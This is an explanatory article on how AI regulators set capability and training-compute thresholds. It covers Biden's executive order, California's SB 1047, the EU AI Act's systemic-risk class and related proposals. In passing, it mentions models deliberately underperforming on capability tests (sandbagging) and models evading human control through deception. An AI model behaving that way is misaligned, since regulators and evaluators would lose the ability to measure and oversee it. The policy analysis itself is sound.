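# Capability thresholds in AI regulation and how regulators track record-setting performance

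## What a capability threshold is and what it is meant to trigger

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an artificial intelligence (AI) model becomes subject to extra safeguards or its developer takes on extra duties. Since 2023 the European Union, the US federal government, California, New York and the leading AI companies have all adopted criteria meant to separate the most capable models from the rest. They wanted strict rules for the most powerful systems without imposing the same burden on everyone who builds software with AI.

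The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time are called frontier models. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, listed seven of them in May 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek's V4. Such a list goes out of date within months because companies keep training better models, so some definitions include a time period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best in performance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

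A law needs a definition that a company can apply to its own product. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that without one, some companies will comply with rules that do not bind them and others will break rules without knowing it.

Most attempts to define a capability threshold rely on one of two measurements. The more direct is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If a model solves 62 of 100 mathematics problems, its score is 62%. The record is the highest score measured so far for any model. The other measurement is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Laws set thresholds such as 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a one followed by 25 or 26 zeros. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates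 that renting chips for a final training run costs about $7 million at the smaller figure and $70 million at the larger. These estimates exclude staff and rest on rather optimistic assumptions.

### The four parts of a threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value on some measure gets more scrutiny. Such thresholds are common in other areas of regulation. For example, a US bank with $250 billion or more in assets gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and a children's product may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead in any part that a child can reach.

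Any such rule can be divided into four parts. The *quantity* is what is measured. The *line* is the threshold value. The *duty* is what follows when the quantity passes that value, and it can range from a letter to a regulator to a ban. The *check* is how someone other than the interested party verifies the measurement. In the lead rule, these are the lead content, 100 parts per million, a prohibition, and a laboratory test.

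The quantity a threshold measures limits which duties it can trigger, because different quantities become known at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release. A rule about how to train a model safely therefore cannot depend on the finished model's test score.

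A rule can look complete even if it includes no check on which companies it covers. *The California Report* cites an earlier AI policy in New York, under which companies decided for themselves whether the rule covered them, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

Sources disagree about which quantity is easiest to check. *The California Report* favours test results because outsiders can repeat the tests, whereas checking compute may require monitoring a developer's machines. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is easier to check because the companies that rent out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing trade secrets, while a capability test requires expertise and access that regulators may lack. The answer depends largely on whether the model has been released, since anyone with access can retest a released model, but testing an unreleased one requires the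 developer's cooperation.

### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by what they measure and what they can be used for. A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation. A capability threshold is a set level of ability, such as being able to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this definition, the risk categories in the EU's AI Act are not risk thresholds, because the Act does not define them by likelihood and severity.

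Regulators ultimately care about risk, but compute is the easiest thing for them to measure. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute tends to lower a model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text), lower loss tends to come with greater ability, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk. These relationships are all loose. Some abilities appear to arrive suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and the harm an ability does depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether the same models help defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with misuse that isn't prevented.

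Koessler and her co-authors conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter for models worth examining, while a capability threshold can determine when a developer must add safety measures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) reaches much the same view from the industry side. By then, capability thresholds had become the most common type in companies' own safety policies, largely as a compromise, because capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk.

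### From a limit on risk to a line on ability

Aviation regulators can set a tolerable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has comparable data for AI, so Koessler and her co-authors use risk thresholds indirectly, to help set capability thresholds. The first step is to decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how an AI system could cause a given harm and identify the capability that would push the risk past that limit. That capability becomes the threshold, and the safeguard attached to it is whatever would bring the risk back within the limit.

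Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn this into arithmetic. For each pathway, expected yearly harm is

*E = N × P × h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm when it does. If an attack has several steps that must all succeed, *P* is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps worked.

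In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to hold hospital computers to ransom. They get into the network with probability 0.2, spread through it with probability 0.2, and lock the files with probability 0.5. The probability that an attempt succeeds, *P*, is therefore 0.02, so 20 attacks succeed. At $5 million each, the harm without AI is $100 million a year. A government decides that no model may add more than $50 million to that. A model that raises the probability of spreading through the network from 0.2 to 0.3 raises *P* to 0.03, so 30 attacks succeed and the added harm is exactly $50 million. The capability threshold is therefore the ability to help a typical criminal, once inside a hospital network, spread through it in three out of ten tries. Testers can check for that ability on a mock network, but they could not test for "$50 million of extra harm" that way.

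Anterola and colleagues account for safeguards by applying a multiplier to the added harm. The multiplier is 1 for a model that the public can use over the internet, and lower if only vetted customers have access. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because users can then copy the model and remove its protections. If vetting lowers the multiplier to 0.2, the model in the example adds $10 million in harm and stays within the limit. With published weights and a multiplier of 2, it adds $100 million.

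Real inputs are much rougher than these. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that tenfold spread carries through the multiplication. They state that their success probabilities and release multipliers are illustrative guesses. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. Deriving a threshold this way does at least let others see and challenge the assumptions, which choosing one by feel does not.

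### Fixed lines and moving lines

A capability threshold can be fixed or move with the best model so far. The EU AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities moves because it refers to the most advanced models. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes more generally that defining the frontier by capability makes it a moving boundary, with no fixed model size or amount of compute.

In another invented example, a regulator uses one benchmark. The fixed line is a score of 60%, and the moving line is the record, so it covers any model that matches or beats the best score to date. Alder scores 62% at the start. A year later a rival releases Birch, which scores 78%. A year after that, a small company releases Cedar, which scores 64%.

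| Time | Record | Over the fixed line (60%) | At the moving line (the record) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62% | Alder | Alder |
| After one year | 78% | Alder, Birch | Birch |
| After two years | 78% | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Birch |

The fixed line eventually covers everyone, including a small company 14 points behind the leader. The moving line always covers the leader, but it stops covering Alder after a year, although Alder can still do everything it could before. It never covers Cedar, even though Cedar scores higher than Alder did at the start, when the regulator was worried about Alder. A drafter could provide that a model stays covered once it has been covered, which would keep Alder in but still leave Cedar out.

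Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the same pattern for compute. In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They expected 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. A threshold that instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would appeal to an agency with a fixed staff, because their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That forecast also has a wide interval, from 6 to 35.

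Regulators can also revise a fixed threshold manually, but this worked poorly for US export controls on supercomputers. Export rules in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped meaning much, and for several years the controls were, according to the Institute for Law & AI, ineffective at best. A threshold that updated automatically would not have solved this, because it would have tracked the wrong quantity. Moving thresholds can also work poorly if progress stalls. Under the Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule, if nobody beat the best older model for a year, that model would be the only one in the category, however close the newer ones came to it.

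Whether regulators should stop regulating Alder depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute level or from its position relative to the frontier, a distinction Kumar and Manning make about compute. One argument for the relative view is that nobody yet knows what new models can do. US chemicals law already works this way, giving special treatment to substances that count as new because they are missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list. Defences may also improve in the meantime, but if hospitals have not fixed their networks, Alder is as useful to a criminal as it ever was. Heim and Koessler accept that a threshold below the frontier could be justified if society fails to keep pace. The problem with a threshold that simply moves with the frontier is that it drops older models automatically, whether or not anyone has checked the defences.

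### Two kinds of error

Any threshold will sometimes catch a harmless model (a false positive) and sometimes miss a dangerous one (a false negative). The Frontier Model Forum warns that compute thresholds can pass over small models with harmful abilities while giving evaluators too many large, harmless ones to test. A threshold based on general test scores can similarly miss a specialised model that is poor at most things but dangerous at one. Capability tests can also miss dangerous models because it is hard to prove that an ability is absent. The tester may not have found the right way to ask, or a company may have picked convenient tests. A model may also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

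Raising a threshold reduces false positives but misses more dangerous models. The balance a regulator can accept depends on the duty the threshold triggers. Suppose 20 models cross it and only three are dangerous. If all 20 must undergo testing, 17 developers lose some time and money, but if all 20 must stay off the market, the public loses 17 useful products. A threshold that only opens an inquiry can therefore be set lower, so that it misses fewer dangerous models. A more careful measurement then determines what happens to each model. US environmental regulators treat pollution this way. An ecological risk assessment first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and the expensive study begins only if it does. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final duties.

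However, *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the possibility that a small start-up would drop a product rather than face an audit, and that heavy demand would encourage auditors to do many audits poorly. It considers letting technically competent regulators grant exemptions quickly. This would help with harmless models above the threshold, but not with dangerous models below it, which would go unreviewed. To catch those, the paper suggests using several thresholds, one for general ability and others for particular dangers, so that a model meeting any one of them would be covered.

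## 2023 to 2024: lawmakers choose training compute over test scores

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first official threshold for frontier models at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute. A California bill, SB 1047, used the same figure in 2024. Earlier in 2023, a new advocacy group had proposed writing a test score into federal law instead, but its proposal quickly ran into problems.

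### A licence at 70% on MMLU

The Center for AI Policy opened in Washington in 2023 to draft and lobby for legislation against catastrophic AI risks. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* (Larsen, 2023), called for a federal authority that would license frontier AI development. In a comment to a federal advisory committee that October, Larsen (2023), the Center's executive director, wrote that companies should need a licence to develop or deploy a new frontier model.

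The Center for AI Policy's definition of frontier AI covered any model that passed at least one of several thresholds, including the amount of training data, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and a score of 70% on a benchmark called MMLU. The Center's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) repeated this rule in response to two senators' licensing plan. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

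In replies to readers, Larsen explained that the Center chose 70% because it was just above the 68.9% scored by Meta's Llama 2, the best model whose weights anyone could download in 2023. Licensing weaker models seemed pointless because anyone who wanted one could use Llama 2 instead, while a stronger open model might serve as the base for something dangerous. Larsen thought that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe.

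Bleys, a reader of the announcement, objected that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 (versions trained further, usually on a small amount of extra data) already scored above 70% and were "laughably far from threats". GPT-4 had reached 89% with careful prompting and corrections for errors in the test, and Bleys expected Llama models to pass 80% within six months. Raising the threshold would not have helped for long. Hobbyists could afford fine-tuning, so they could push a harmless model past almost any score that the best open model had nearly reached. Another reader searched a model-sharing site for "Llama-2", got 3,276 results, and took the proposal to mean government review for each. Someone else predicted that an agency facing thousands of requests would either harass everybody or approve everything.

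Larsen replied that the definition only determined which models the agency would have authority over, and that clearly harmless ones would get a fast-track exemption. Existing open models would also be exempt. He dropped the training-data threshold, which had covered nearly every recent open language model, and planned a lower tier of models whose developers would only have to report.

The Center's model bill of April 2024 used training compute as its first threshold. A model below 10<sup>24</sup> operations would start with no duties. Above that, the developer would have to test the model every month during training, and stop and report if it reached 80% on any listed benchmark. The developer would then need permits for further work. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *RTFB* (2024), a clause-by-clause reading of the bill, that developers would also have to register the system's final benchmark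 scores before training began, when nobody could know them.

### The executive order's two definitions

Executive Order 14110 contained one definition in words and another in numbers. The definition in words set a capability threshold but did not specify a test or a score. It described a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly useful model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Examples included helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if safeguards kept users from using these abilities.

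The order told the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for the reporting duties and update them regularly. Until it did, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The thousandfold lower threshold is sensible because a specialised biology model can be dangerous at a size that would be unremarkable for a chatbot. It also implies that the same amount of compute does not mean the same danger in every field.

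Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, report how they protected the model's weights from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully. They did not need permission to train or release a model. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, the most capable models of the time had used 5×10<sup>25</sup> operations or fewer, so the order was aimed at a generation of models that companies had not yet built.

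President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government has since opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

### How SB 1047 dropped its capability test

SB 1047 proposed heavier duties at the same threshold. Developers would have to make sure their models could not cause serious harms such as cyberattacks or the creation of a chemical weapon, according to *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (He, 2024). No existing model was covered in March 2024, but one might be within a year.

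The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its developer had trained it with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or with enough operations that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. The second condition was meant to keep the law useful as training methods improved, but it was awkward to apply. If nobody had yet trained a model with that many operations, a developer would have had to guess how one would have scored.

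After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the capability condition with a cost condition. The final text covered a model only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuned versions of covered models had separate thresholds of 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations and $10 million. Because "and" had replaced "or", the second condition now narrowed the bill's coverage instead of widening it, as three invented future models show.

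| Invented future model | May 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 2×10<sup>26</sup> operations, $150 million | Covered | Covered |
| 2×10<sup>26</sup> operations, $40 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations, $7 million, as able as a 10<sup>26</sup> model of 2024 | Covered | Not covered |

From January 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but changing the $100 million cost threshold would have required a new statute, so the agency would have had little power over efficient models. Even if it had lowered the compute threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the $7 million model would still have fallen below the cost threshold.

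Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds from this period. It recommends using compute only as a first filter.

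One of their reasons is that developers can work out the number in advance. A common rule of thumb for language models is

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

where *C* is training compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Both inputs are in the training plan. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4×10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than 1% of the executive order's line. The fine-tuned Llama models that passed 70% on MMLU were therefore nowhere near it.

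The number of operations in a training run can also be worked out from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI at the time, performs 1.9×10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at its full speed. At that speed, 20,000 of them would need about 26 weeks to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A run of that size would take longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed, so it is hard to start one by accident.

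There is no standard method for counting training compute, but Heim and Koessler think the details matter little because compute for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20% counting error amounts to roughly seven weeks of growth. Compute is also harder to manipulate than test scores. A developer can stay under the threshold by training with less compute, but with the same methods this produces a weaker model, which is acceptable to the regulator.

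Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold exempts small firms and most academics. The loose link between compute and ability rests on scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and loss. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator could even require precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them once the model proves harmless.

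Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute was a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler answer that this criticism overlooks the limited role they propose for the threshold. Their defence fits the executive order well, because crossing its threshold mainly meant reporting to the government, but it fits SB 1047 less well, because that bill would have used compute to decide who had to prevent catastrophic harm.

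### Why ability is hard to write into a statute

Lawyers had further reasons to prefer a count of operations. A company can tell whether it used 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but as *Legal Considerations* points out, nobody can determine objectively whether a model shows "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks, which the executive order's verbal definition required. Vague wording in the order did limited harm because Commerce was supposed to supply the details. Under a statute without such an instruction, companies would have to wait for a court to interpret the wording.

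A legislature can leave the details to an agency, which usually has more expertise and can change a rule faster than lawmakers can change a statute. Even so, a US federal agency normally has to publish its proposal, take public comments, answer them and then wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. This takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months more. Agencies can skip steps for good cause. The Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait in October 2023 when it restricted sales of AI chips to China.

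In 2024 the Supreme Court made this kind of delegation riskier. Its *Loper Bright* decision ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous federal law. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to regulate "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that this included motors up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. After *Loper Bright*, a court would be more likely to decide for itself which reading is more faithful to the statute.

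If a federal statute set its threshold at "as capable as a 10<sup>26</sup> model of 2024" without telling an agency to turn those words into a number, developers could bring the same kind of lawsuit against any number the agency chose. Congress can avoid this by explicitly giving the agency that power, but it has to decide how broad the power should be. Permission to adjust a compute figure may not let the agency switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough. A very broad grant could face constitutional objections that Congress is giving away major decisions.

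These arguments concern federal law, so they do not directly explain what happened in California. *Legal Considerations* also acknowledges that wording based on ability should age better than a compute figure, because it keeps its meaning when training methods improve. A compute figure is clear when the law passes but can become less relevant each year.

### What efficiency gains do to a fixed line

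How quickly that happens depends on how fast developers learn to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year, using a common scale built from many benchmark scores. If an ability needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, then after *t* years it needs

*C(t) = 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>t</sup>*

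The table compares this with a twofold yearly gain, the rate that one reader of the Center for AI Policy's announcement assumed in 2023.

| Years from now | Operations needed, twofold gain a year | Operations needed, sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 | 5.0×10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7×10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 | 2.5×10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8×10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 | 1.3×10<sup>25</sup> | 4.6×10<sup>23</sup> |

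At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for an ability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> operations falls below 10<sup>25</sup>, the EU's threshold for presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities, in about 15 months. At the twofold rate, this takes more than three years. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $70 million. Two years of sixfold gains would cut that to about $2 million for the same ability, even if chips got no cheaper.

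The sixfold figure is an estimated average, and a small company may not know the methods that produce the gains at a leading one. The arithmetic also describes how a fixed ability takes less compute over time, which matters most for companies that follow the leaders. A threshold could still cover the leaders if they used every gain in efficiency to train even larger models. But leading models can also fall below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

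Heim and Koessler expected efficiency gains to weaken the threshold gradually. If efficiency doubled every year, a legislature might keep up by revisiting the threshold every few years, but with sixfold annual gains, a threshold that is right when a bill passes is 36 times too high two years later.

### Reasoning training and the end of the pretraining era

Another problem is that models can also gain abilities after pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. The scaling laws behind compute thresholds describe pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which had then gone through extensive reinforcement learning, where a model works through problems step by step and training reinforces the reasoning that leads to correct answers. That December Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computing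 power keeps growing while the supply of text from the internet does not. If he is right, pretraining compute will become a less and less reliable guide for regulators to what a model can do.

For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, which comes to about 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> operations by the rule of thumb. It solved 39.2% of the problems on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which added reasoning training to the same base model and solved 79.8%, about the same as o1. DeepSeek said the extra training cost $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3. The score doubled for roughly 5% more money, and both models stayed below 4% of the executive order's compute threshold.

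Heim and Koessler cited estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute, but they advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They argued that the scaling laws gave no basis for including later compute, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that regulators could not sensibly recount every time another company modified a model.

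Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count compute used after pretraining as well. California's current definition, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a recital in the EU AI Act also favours the wider count. This closes a loophole that would grow if companies came to use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. It would have made almost no difference for R1, whose added training was small. Counts of training compute also exclude the compute a reasoning model uses when it answers, although such models often do better when they get longer to work on a problem.

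### Updating the line, or adding a second one

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. The Institute for Law & AI compares thresholds to speed limits, which governments set even though 65 miles per hour is no less arbitrary than 66. Heim and Koessler respond that regulators should update the number and combine it with other measures.

Updating the threshold is harder than lowering it on a schedule, since it may need to move in either direction, according to Heim and Koessler. They see reason to lower it as algorithms improve, and to raise it if models near the threshold prove harmless or if cheaper computing brings many small firms under rules that burden them heavily. One reader of the Center's announcement suggested halving the threshold every year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as estimated, that threshold would be nine times too high after two years. An agency that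 took two years to write each new rule would do worse, because efficiency would have improved 36-fold before the rule took effect.

A lower compute threshold also requires a way to sort the additional models it covers. Heim and Koessler suggest using capability tests to identify the most able models and user numbers to identify the most widely used. How a law combines these measures matters as much as which ones it uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes covering developers that have trained a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Requiring both keeps small firms out but, like the final text of SB 1047, leaves out capable models trained with less compute. Covering those models would require an alternative test, most obviously one of capability, but drafters chose compute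 in the first place because capability is hard to measure.

Some critics would accept those difficulties. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model, which would avoid a new argument about every training run. Bleys suggested a similar rule in 2023 for any organisation with an AI computing budget above $100 million.

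*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that definitions based on operations may not last as training becomes more efficient. In July 2026, Congress was still considering a bill with such a definition, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill defines a frontier model by the same 10<sup>26</sup> operations as Biden's order, but also counts compute from later substantial modifications. If efficiency had improved sixfold a year since October 2023, a threshold meant to capture the same level of ability would have needed to be about 140 times lower by July 2026.

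## 2024 to 2026: the EU ties its line to the most advanced models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines its most strictly regulated class of models by comparison with the best models in existence. This standard rises as the best models improve, whereas California's abandoned test would have kept comparing new models with those of 2024. The Act also has a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the one in President Biden's order, so that companies can tell early whether a model is likely to qualify. That number stays the same until the European Commission, the EU's executive, changes it, which it had not done by late July 2026, days before it gained the power to enforce these rules.

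### How a model enters the class

Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if its capabilities match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The Act singles these models out because systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, according to *Recital 111*, one of its explanatory passages, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale through the products built on a model, and significantly affects the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

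The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can be classified as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model qualifies automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it finds equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a scientific panel of independent experts.

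On the automatic route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The count toward this threshold includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

When designating models, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The list, as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, begins with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and training compute. Cost, training time or energy use can help indicate the compute used. The list then covers the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences. The remaining criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cover benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that autonomy or tool use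 can be decisive.

Suppose the invented models Alder, Birch and Cedar are all on sale in the EU two years after Alder's release, and Birch holds the record at 78%.

| Model | Training operations | Score | Registered EU business users | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3×10<sup>25</sup> | 62% | 3,000 | In the class, by the compute presumption |
| Birch | 2×10<sup>26</sup> | 78% | 40,000 | In the class, by compute and by capability |
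| Cedar | 4×10<sup>24</sup> | 64% | 12,000 | Outside, unless the Commission designates it |

Cedar is more capable than Alder but falls outside because its developer trained it efficiently. Its popularity gives the Commission a reason to act. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That presumption settles only one criterion, so the Commission would still have to weigh the others before deciding.

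### Notification and rebuttal

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the capability condition, or after it becomes known that the model will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says early notice matters most for the compute threshold, because developers plan large training runs and allocate computing power in advance. A developer that books enough chips for 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations therefore has to notify the Commission before it has a model to test.

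The company can argue in its notification that the model should, as an exception, be left out of the class because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The company has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains in the class.

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado describes this as a chance to show that a model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The wording of Article 52 is narrower. Alder's developer could easily show that its model is 16 points behind Birch, but that alone would not prove that Alder poses no systemic risk. If the Commission accepted Maldonado's reading, any company could escape the compute presumption by falling far enough behind, so the relative definition would matter a great deal. If it applied the text literally, few companies seeking to escape the presumption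 would gain much from being behind.

If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has reported to it, it can designate the model itself. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with detailed new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets.

### What counts as a recorded capability

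The Act does not appoint anyone to keep the records its definition refers to. Developers publish scores for their own models and outside evaluators publish others, often using different methods. Because companies have to notify the Commission, each one makes the first judgement about its own model. The Commission can disagree, and a dispute could end up before the EU's Court of Justice.

Article 51 also doesn't name any benchmark. Recital 111 says that the tools for assessing high-impact capabilities should be strong predictors of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk, so a record in a single subject would be weak evidence. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at competition mathematics, though its training used only about a third of the operations in the EU's compute threshold. If R1 had matched o1 in all areas, it would have qualified on capability without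 triggering the presumption. With only a mathematics score as evidence, DeepSeek could reasonably have argued that R1 did or did not qualify.

Records set by unreleased models probably do not count. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. On a literal reading, a company could have a much stronger model in its laboratory without raising the standard for anyone else. This is fairer to competitors, who cannot know what that model can do, but the standard can be months behind the most advanced models that exist.

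The phrase "the most advanced" models is plural, so it more naturally refers to a leading group than to the record holder alone. On that reading, a model meets the capability test if it matches any member of the group. A new record raises the standard only when the weakest member drops out of the group, and the Act does not specify how far behind the record a model must be for that to happen. If the phrase meant only the record holder, a new model that scored one point lower would not meet the test.

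The text is also unclear about whether an older model can leave the class. Article 51's test is whether a model "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, and the models it must match keep changing, which suggests that it can leave. The duty to keep the list up to date also makes more sense if models can come off it. But a company must argue for exemption when it notifies, and Article 52 provides for later reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated, so a model that entered automatically has no explicit way to leave.

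For most large models this does not matter, because the amount of compute used to train a model never decreases. Alder used 3×10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the presumption still applies to it after Birch overtakes it. Under a purely moving line, Alder would no longer qualify. But a model like R1, which could qualify on capability alone, might stop qualifying after a better one appears.

The question is more pressing for models on the market before 2 August 2025, because the Act gives their developers until 2 August 2027 to comply. Newer models will have overtaken nearly all of them by then. If being overtaken were enough to leave the class, a model below the compute threshold could leave before its developer had to meet the duties.

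### What systemic-risk developers must do

Once a model is in the class, its developer must evaluate it, test it by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce its risks, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises. Article 55, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, also requires the developer to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The developer must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These rules don't require official approval before release, so they are lighter than the licences the Center for AI Policy wanted, but heavier than the reporting duties in Biden's order.

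The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in more detail how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign have to show compliance another way. Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply until the EU has a harmonised technical standard. Those that follow the standard would then be presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

The Code covers four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. Its safety and security chapter also covers a model's autonomous abilities and the model's use in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The AI Office's July 2026 account of the rules, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), also includes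 threats to fundamental rights.

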